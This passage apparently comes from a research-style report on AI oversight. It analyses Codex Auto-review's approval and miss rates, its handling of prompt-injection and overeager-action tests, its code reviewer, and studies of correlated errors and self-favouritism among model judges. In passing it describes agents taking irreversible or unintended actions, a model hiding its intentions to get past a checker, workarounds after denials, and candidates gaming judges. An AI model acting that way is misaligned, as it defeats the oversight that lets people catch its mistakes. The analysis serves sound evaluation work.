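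With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. This 240-to-1 ratio is in line with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the ratio depends heavily on how the user has set up the sandbox. OpenAI advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a folder that Codex often needs.

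The sandbox also determines which actions the checker reviews, so harm can occur even when the checker makes no mistakes. For example, Codex may edit project files without review, so it could overwrite work that the developer hasn't yet saved to version control.

### What a 99.1% approval rate measures

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in a test on OpenAI's internal traffic from March 2026. OpenAI also reports a 99.93% approval rate for all actions, but that figure includes actions that stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

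The test behind the 99.1% figure used requests that users had approved, which were not necessarily harmless. Trębacz and colleagues say that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, and testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Some of the checker's denials may therefore have been right, so the remaining 0.9% is not necessarily its false-alarm rate.

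Suppose the test contained 1,000 requests, of which the checker denied nine, and suppose it catches about 90% of dangerous actions. The false-alarm rate then depends on how many dangerous requests the users had approved:

| Dangerous requests among the 1,000 | Correct denials | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 5 | about 4.5 | about 4.5 | about 0.45% |
| 10 | about 9 | about 0 | about 0% |

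So the false-alarm rate on these requests is probably no higher than about 0.9%, which is useful for developers worried about interruptions. But the approval rate doesn't measure how safe the checker is, since a checker that approved everything would score 100%. The test also left out requests that users had refused, where a second opinion might have mattered most.

### Recall on synthetic cases

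OpenAI's ordinary traffic contains few dangerous actions, so Trębacz and colleagues measured recall mainly on synthetic ones. Their overeager cases cover unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and operations that can't be undone. The prompt-injection cases contain text that an outsider wrote to redirect the agent.

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
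| Prompt injection: all categories, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

Codex's checker therefore missed 9.7% of overeager actions. Auto mode's missed 17%, but Anthropic used real incidents, so the difference doesn't show that Codex has the better checker. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many cases they used or how closely those cases resemble what Codex does in practice.

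The two prompt-injection figures differ because the checker allowed more of the deletions and changes to data. Trębacz and colleagues say it mostly allowed these because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the misses are labeling errors, and the 90.2% figure is too low.

The MonitoringBench figure is based on a looser standard than the others, because a whole run counts as caught if the checker would reject any action in it, even if that action is harmless or comes after the harmful one. A checker that denied 0.9% of actions at random would "catch" 36% of runs with 50 reviewed actions.

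OpenAI says Auto-review does not guarantee security, and it doesn't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees in future. Its testers found cases where Auto-review wrongly approved commands. Auto-review also isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends other monitoring for that, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

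### After a denial

The checker gives a reason for each denial, and the controller passes that reason to the primary model with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The primary model has to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, it found an acceptable solution on its own more than half the time.

The controller stops the turn after three denials in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. If false alarms were independent and occurred 0.9% of the time, the chance that any three given reviews were all false alarms would be less than one in a million. The limit is therefore much more likely to stop an agent that keeps trying to do the same thing than one that runs into unrelated false alarms. The repeated action may still be legitimate, like the authorised refund that PolicyGuard blocked three times.

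A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes back to the checker, which receives information about the approval but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### A newer Codex with the same published figures

In April, the checker ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. According to *GPT-6 Astra Arrives* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI retired GPT-5.4 on 31 August for people who use Codex through a ChatGPT account. The checker may also have moved to a newer model, although OpenAI's documentation doesn't name one. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and at working out what the user wanted, so a change of model could have lowered both error rates.

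No newer error rates seem to be available. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, August 2026) describes a new command-line option for turning on Auto-review but still quotes the April results.

The primary models have changed as well. Vaughan reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,000 coding tasks inside OpenAI. If dangerous requests also halved, from 5 in 1,000 to 2.5, and the checker's error rates stayed the same as in the table's middle row, about a third of its denials would be correct, down from about half.

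### What the code reviewer can read and run

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer, which examines pull requests before developers merge them into a project. As of October 2025, it handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. By that December, it was also reviewing every pull request inside the company.

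Many earlier code reviewers received only the diff, a list of the lines that a change adds or removes. This is fast, but the reviewer can't see how the change affects the rest of the program. Suppose a developer changes a function to return a refund in cents instead of dollars. The diff may look fine, but a payment function in another file still treats the number as dollars and turns a $54.04 refund into $5,404. A reviewer can find the error only if it can open the other file.

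OpenAI's code reviewer can search the whole project and run code. Trębacz and colleagues had people judge comments that models made on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also many wrong ones. Letting it search the project and run code helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

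### Precision before recall

Trębacz and colleagues traded some recall for higher precision. A developer who keeps getting wrong or trivial comments may stop reading them, and would then miss the real bugs the reviewer finds.

They express the value of a comment as the expected saving if it is right, minus the cost of checking it, minus the expected damage if it is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the comment is right, *S* the saving from a correct comment, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the additional cost of a false alarm. The comment is worth making if

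*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0,

or, rearranged, if

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check, and the trust lost to a false alarm is as bad as losing another ten minutes. If a bug would take an hour to fix later, the reviewer should comment when the comment is at least 21% likely to be right. If the bug would take ten minutes, the comment should be at least 75% likely to be right. A comment that would save only four minutes isn't worth making even when it is certainly correct, because checking it takes five. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, which isn't worth reporting even though it is a real mistake.

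How many problems the reviewer should report depends on the project, so developers can tell it to report only the most critical ones or as many as possible. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* explains that they can put custom rules in a file called AGENTS.md.

When OpenAI uses models to check code during training, it instead prioritizes catching mistakes over avoiding false alarms, because no developer has to read the objections. The training checks can also use extra information about the task, while the code reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker used for both jobs might fail at both.

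### Thinking time and model-written code

Writing a correct code change often requires a broad search, while finding a fault may take only a few targeted checks. Trębacz and colleagues tested how much effort checking needs by varying the reviewer's thinking budget, the amount of text it could generate while working. They used problems that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and that people had confirmed.

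GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of the known serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. A larger token budget mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. But at every budget it found a smaller share of the problems in model-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on model-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. A company that shortens reviews to save money would therefore weaken them more for code written by its agents.

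This is recall on known bugs, which may be easier to find than the rest. The test set leaves out any bug that both the earlier reviewer and the people checking it missed. It also can't show whether a new comment is a false alarm or a real bug that was missed before, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, so the reported drop in false alarms is less certain than the recall results.

The results from everyday use also differ by whether Codex or a person wrote the code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The overall figure was 52.7%. If all three percentages describe the same set of comments, at most about one comment in nine was on code written by Codex, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how well the reviewer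 handles such code.

Trębacz and colleagues read the seven-point gap as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code, but note that the two groups may contain different work. The gap could also mean that the reviewer is worse at judging model-written code. The reviewer and the Codex that wrote the code run on the same underlying model, so they may share some blind spots.

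None of these percentages measures precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or change correct code because the comment sounds convincing. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz said even experienced engineers found it hard to judge whether a comment on someone else's code was correct.

### Why only one of them blocks

An action outside the sandbox, such as sending a password to a stranger's server, can be impossible to reverse. A proposed code change has no effect on the project until someone merges it, and developers can restore the old code from version control afterwards. Restoring the code doesn't undo everything, though. If the faulty refund function had gone live, the shop would still have had to recover the money.

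The code reviewer also has more time than Auto-review, which has to answer while the agent waits and may get many requests in a session. Before Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduced its AI reviewer, projects often waited hours for a colleague's first review, according to its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). An AI code reviewer can therefore spend several minutes running tests without delaying anyone.

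The most important difference may be who is available to decide. Someone who opens a pull request can read a comment and often has context that the reviewer lacks, such as why the code has to work in an unusual way. People use Auto-review so that they can let the agent work unattended. If it only attached warnings, the user would probably read them too late. Only the primary model would receive them in time, and OpenAI doesn't want to rely on that model's judgement at the boundary.

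Mistaken objections from the two reviewers also have different consequences. When Auto-review wrongly denies an action, Codex usually finds another way to continue, so the mistake often causes only a detour. If the code reviewer's comments were binding, about 47% of them would hold up a change over something the author currently chooses to leave as it is. Some of those authors are wrong, but the reviewer would need to be much more precise to justify stopping all of them.

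An agent's actions need to be checked as well as its final code, because the agent could upload a private file while writing a flawless pull request. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 people who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

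### Code reviewers that block or approve

Code review can also be binding. Cloudflare's reviewer, for example, blocks a merge when it finds a serious problem. OpenAI may now have a reviewer that can block code too, judging by the headline of a September 2026 report in The New Stack, which Four Signals lists as *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code*. The 2025 description of a reviewer that leaves every decision to the author may therefore no longer fit all of OpenAI's work.

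Other companies let the checker approve changes. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes a tool that lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The tool is based on a system at Meta that automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. People still review the risky changes.

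A reviewer that only comments can favour precision, because a person may still catch the bugs it misses, and false alarms waste that person's time. Once its approval is enough to merge a change, avoiding missed bugs matters more. A missed bug then goes straight into the program, while a false alarm only sends a good change to a person who would have reviewed it anyway. A company should therefore measure an advisory reviewer's miss rate, including on bugs that no earlier reviewer had found, before letting it approve changes automatically.

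## Experiments on errors that the primary and the checker share

OpenAI's code reviewer runs on the same model as the Codex that writes the code, and PolicyGuard usually makes a separate call to the primary model. If the checker is prone to the same errors as the primary, it will approve some of the mistakes it is meant to catch. Using a checker from another company helps only if that company's model makes different mistakes.

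### When both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Overall agreement would have been misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

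When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two of the HELM models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

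Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so unrelated models could also pick the same wrong option more often than random choice would predict. But a checker that picks the same wrong option as the primary is no more useful if it did so independently.

Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Agreement also rose with accuracy. For two HELM models of average accuracy from different developers, the regression predicts 60% agreement, compared with about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

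Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of that increase. Suppose 3% of the questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Those questions could account for 30% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 90%, but only 7.5% of those of a model that scores 60%. Two excellent models would then seem to share many errors on questions that both had answered correctly.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another's. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the model it grades is right on 60:

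| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 55 | 5 |
| Model wrong | 25 | 15 |

If the model and the judge choose the same wrong option on 9 of the 15 questions that both get wrong, their answers match on 64 questions. The judge therefore rejects five right answers, accepts nine wrong ones, and gives the model 64% instead of 60%. With independent errors, their answers would match on only about 51 questions, and the judge would underrate the model.

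If the weaker model is the judge, the answers still match on 64 questions, so it scores the stronger model at 64% instead of 80%. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges likewise overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own family, and underrated more accurate ones.

These judges never read a draft or any evidence. A checker that receives the tool results can reject a wrong answer it would otherwise have given, so the experiment applies only to checkers that rely on their training alone.

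### How correlation weakens a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of bad drafts. If their misses are independent, both miss *m*² of them. If the misses have correlation *r*, the covariance adds *r* times the product of their standard deviations. Each standard deviation is the square root of *m*(1 − *m*), so the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

With a miss rate of 20%, the results are:

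| Correlation | Bad drafts that both miss | First checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three times as many bad drafts get past both as when their errors are independent, even though each checker is just as accurate. People and models can also share errors, as Anthropic's testers and the auto mode checker did.

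Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the version of this formula for unequal miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one experiment, 15 models from five families judged the same true and false statements. The experiment mainly used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that estimate a model's verdict from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within a family. With another type of probe, the share was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

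The formula shows why switching to a checker from a different family may help so little. If two checkers from one family each miss 20% of errors and their correlation is 0.36, they both miss the same 9.8%. Replacing one with an equally accurate checker from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers that overlap to 8.2%. If the replacement misses 25% of errors, the overlap is about 9.5%, which removes nearly all of the benefit. A company should therefore compare the checkers' accuracy as well as who made them.

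Adding more checkers doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to a support check. The majority answer of 100 people served as the key. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with average correlation *r*, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

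*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For the nine judges, this is about 2.2. However many similar judges joined them, the number could never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best judge alone was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

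People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings. Kohli accounted for how much people disagreed about each item, but that disagreement explained only a small part of the shortfall compared with independent voting.

### A miss rate depends on whose errors the checker sees

The same arithmetic applies to a primary model and its checker. Suppose the primary gives a wrong answer to 10% of questions, and the checker, relying on its own knowledge, would believe the wrong answer to 10% of questions. If the correlation between these errors is *r*, the checker accepts a fraction 0.1 + 0.9*r* of the primary's errors.

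The checker misses 19% of the errors when the primary comes from another company and the correlation is 0.1, and 46% when the primary comes from the checker's own family and the correlation is 0.4. A company that tested the checker on drafts from the other company's model and then used it with the related primary would get more than twice as many misses as it expected.

OpenAI measured its Codex checker mainly on synthetic cases, which may not contain the mistakes that Codex and the checker share. The 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for auto mode doesn't have this problem, because the overeager actions came from Claude itself. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge fixed statements, and they warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, so their results don't show how large the effect of shared errors is in practice.

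### Shared ignorance and favouritism

A checker can approve a related model's bad draft for two reasons. With shared ignorance, the checker makes the same factual error as the model that wrote the draft. With favouritism, it rates the draft too highly because the writing or reasoning resembles its own. These problems need different remedies, because a tool result can correct an error about what a customer paid but won't stop a checker from favouring a familiar style.

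In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judge models' scores were linked to their similarity to the models they judged. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

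The measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its expected agreement depends on the two models' accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions, and the measure doesn't count this agreement as similarity. Choosing the same wrong option raises the similarity score. The calculation uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

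All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. If their free-text answers were about as accurate as their multiple-choice answers, the judge accepted at least half of the small Qwen model's wrong answers and at least a third of Llama's.

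Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. But shared mistakes would produce the same scores, because a judge without an answer key approves answers that match its own, and similar models give many of the same wrong answers. They also found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, so this problem could grow as models improve.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could tell which answer was right. Each of 11 judge models compared its own answer with one from another model, without being told which model wrote which. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

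Strong models often preferred their own answers, and the answers they preferred were usually right. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics problems and 73% of the time on factual questions.

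The 97% and the 86% are compatible because Qwen's answer was usually the right one. Suppose it is right in 96 of 100 pairs in which only one answer is right. If Qwen, as the judge, chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, it is right about 97% of the time when it chooses its own answer. It still catches at most 14% of its own errors, even though each pair includes the right answer. A company that measured only how often the judge was right would rate it highly despite these missed errors.

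Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to stick with the ones they gave, perhaps partly because their remaining mistakes are on harder problems. Judges that reasoned at length before choosing stuck with wrong answers less often, which suggests that some of these errors come from repeating a mistaken line of thought. To isolate favouritism, Chen and colleagues would have needed to compare each judge's own wrong answers with equally wrong answers by other models.

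*CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares model judges with people, which helps to separate favouritism from differences in quality. The researchers had models write Chinese stories whose characters sometimes switch to English. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the stories out of 20 without being told which model had written them. Three people scored 180 short stories and 144 long ones. For each story, the researchers subtracted the people's average score from the judge's.

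On the short stories, GPT-5.6 Sol showed a clear preference for its own family:

| Comparison | Difference in excess score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its own stories and those of other families | 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.68 |
| Stories by related GPT models and those of other families | 0.52 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| Its own stories and those of related GPT models | −0.07 | −0.35 to 0.16 |

The GPT judge favoured related models about as much as itself, so replacing the checker with another model from the same family might not remove the bias. The half-point bias is about a quarter of the gap between the best and worst models on the short stories. The ranking stayed the same when Jiang and colleagues excluded the GPT judge's scores for GPT models, so the bias didn't affect the ranking in this case.

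They found no such preference in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, or in either judge on the long stories. This is weak evidence of no preference, because each judge scored only 15 of its own short stories and 12 of its own long ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the long stories, the confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +1.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped write the story prompts, which may have suited the GPT models. We also can't infer from a slight preference in scoring fiction how often a checker would wrongly approve a refund.

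### A different design with the same errors

One possible remedy is a checker that works differently, such as a decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text. Microsoft's Decision-1 is one example. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language models as judges. The judges applied written criteria to texts that people had already rated, including essays, chatbot replies and dialogues.

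Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of ratings. Of the 252 verdicts the three language models gave on the same items, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have. For the Decider's most confident errors, the language models repeated 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

The baseline is as high as 50% because it allows for judges that are generally too strict or too lenient. For each error, it is based on how often the language model gave the same wrong rating to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. The excess over this baseline therefore comes from judges being wrong on the same texts, beyond any shared tendency to mark low.

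Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case every judge was missing the same information. The Decider has a more direct link with one of the judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, because its developers used labels from a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to train it.

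The overlap limits the gain from combining the two kinds of judge. In a cascade, the decision model settles the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to a language model. A cascade can beat the language model alone only if the decision model correctly settles some cases that the language model would have gotten wrong. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main tests, cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. Cascades can still save money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

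### What the scores can't reveal

If several judges share an error, their scores contain no sign of it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this with a short argument. Write judge *j*'s score for a reply as its true quality plus that judge's error:

*s*ⱼ = *q* + *e*ⱼ.

Now add any amount *h* to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error. Every score stays the same:

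*s*ⱼ = (*q* + *h*) + (*e*ⱼ − *h*).

Suppose three checkers all give a reply 8 out of 10. The reply may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three may have overrated it by 3 points. If the shared error can vary from reply to reply, you can't tell it apart from real quality using the scores alone, even with thousands of replies. Averaging the scores reduces the errors that differ between checkers but not the error they share.

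How much the judges disagree can also be misleading. They disagree a lot when their errors are large but independent, even though their average is fairly accurate, and they agree when they share one large error that makes the average badly wrong.

Retry loops make shared errors more dangerous. Afrin and Shihab analyse a system that generates several candidates and picks the one the judges score highest. Such a system tends to pick candidates that the judges overrate. Their upper bound on the expected amount by which the judges overrate the chosen candidate grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it is about 1.6 times as large for 16 candidates as for three.

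Suppose the primary model can't solve a task, and a pass-or-fail checker accepts each wrong draft with an independent probability of 20%. The chance that the checker has accepted a wrong draft is 49% after three drafts and 97% after 16, the maximum in Spring AI's demonstration. The loop would usually end with a wrong answer that the checker had approved. In practice, the checker may keep rejecting the same mistake for the same reason, so the probability would rise more slowly.

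Finding a shared error therefore requires information from outside the scores, such as a person's verdict, a software test result or a reliable database record. Another language model is a poor substitute because, if its ratings are noisy, the noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside sources with independent errors can solve this problem, and they suggest sources that work differently, such as an exact program and a separate judge.

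### Looking for shared errors with contradictions and activations

The proof leaves one other option, which is to make an assumption about the answers. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both must share an error. One can detect this error without knowing which statement is true.

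Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true statement, and the contradiction reveals the shared error. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true statement, so its two answers are consistent and a test for shared contradictions can't detect the error. Six per cent is therefore a lower limit on the shared error rate, and the real rate could be much higher.

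A company could ask the checker, in separate calls, whether an order qualifies for a refund and whether it fails to qualify. Two yeses would show that the checker is unreliable on that order, but a yes and a no would not show that it is right. The method also requires two statements that can't both be true, because otherwise accepting both might not be a mistake.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether probes on the models' activations could detect errors that the written answers missed. They first adjusted the answers so that both methods labeled statements true equally often. Both models accepted the same false statement 13.3% of the time when judged by their answers and 9.1% when judged by the probes. The improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated between the models as those of the answers (0.28 compared with 0.25).

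They then trained a detector to find false statements among those that both models' probes had accepted. Given one false statement and one true one, the detector rated the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time. On a type of data it hadn't seen in training, this fell to about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. On simple factual statements, checking the most suspicious 10% found 78% of the shared errors when the detector had been trained on similar statements, but only 38% when it hadn't.

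Reading both models' activations together worked no better than reading only the better model's. A stronger probe, trained just to recognise true statements, beat the special detector, scoring about 90%. So the detector wasn't finding a distinctive mark of shared error, and the most useful step was to build a more accurate judge. Most companies that rent a model over the internet can't read its activations anyway.

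### VeriHarness: the same model with more evidence

A model can still find some of its own mistakes. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) used the same model to do the work and to check it, and the results improved. The researchers, from Google Cloud and the University of Cambridge, tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on long professional tasks that produce reports, spreadsheets or code.

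The model first attempts each task ten times. A checker then receives all ten attempts and the source files, but no answer key. It has tools for searching files and running calculations, and a library of 18 written skills that describe common mistakes and how to find them. One skill, for instance, explains how to compare a workbook's formulas with their stored values.

In the paper's illustration, the task is to find a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts take a figure of 100 million from a draft report, and a third takes 120 million from the final one. All three give the amount in dollars. The checking then has three stages:

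1. One call examines the points on which the attempts disagree. It finds that the final report replaced the draft and chooses 120 million.
2. A separate call looks for mistakes in the points on which they agree. It reads the source and finds that the currency should be euros.
3. A third call, in a fresh context, weighs the evidence from both, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

A majority vote would have chosen 100 million dollars, with both the wrong figure and the wrong currency.

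The scores below are averages over five benchmarks:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Checker with tools and revision, but no special procedure or skills | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness without skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| VeriHarness with both investigations in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

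VeriHarness gained 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude. A simpler checker that could consult the files and revise the work achieved more than half of that gain. The skills added about 2 points, and separate contexts for the two investigations added just under 1. Even the simpler versions checked finished work in a new context, so these results don't show how much a new context helps compared with a model reviewing its work in the same conversation. PolicyGuard's self-review test comes closer to measuring that.

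Zhang and colleagues give four reasons why the same model can do better as a checker. The ten attempts may include alternatives that a single attempt would miss. The checker can concentrate on particular claims instead of the whole task. It can look up evidence that the attempts left out. It also has the skills, which describe where mistakes tend to occur. In each case, the checker has information or instructions that the model lacked when it did the work, so the result is compatible with the evidence on shared ignorance.

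Shared errors were still the hardest to remove. On one set of banking, law and consulting tasks, when all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Choosing the best attempt raised the score by 6.1 points when the ten final answers differed and by 0.6 points when they were all the same.

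Correcting shared errors requires revision, because none of the attempts contains the right answer. When investigating agreed points was the only step switched on, scores rose by about 3 points, so the model seems to have found some errors that it had made in all ten attempts. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, the model never rejected an agreed claim that was right, but it approved many that were wrong. In about 70% of those cases, it confirmed a correct intermediate result, while the mistake was in a later step.

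A customer-service checker usually has a few seconds to check one draft. VeriHarness needs ten attempts at the same task, and checking them with Claude costs about $4 before any revision. The attempts also have to run where they can't change anything, because ten attempts at a refund could otherwise send the money ten times. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out checkers based on other models, so their results don't show whether a different model with the same tools and skills would have found more of the shared errors.

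They did improve the checker without changing the model. After each round of practice tasks, Claude read the graders' verdicts on its failures and wrote new skills. Starting with an empty skill library, Claude raised its score on new tasks by 11.0 points on the banking, law and consulting benchmark and by 5.7 points on a spreadsheet benchmark. The graders supplied the kind of outside information that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires. On both benchmarks, Claude learned to warn that a recalculation matching the ten attempts doesn't confirm that they are right.
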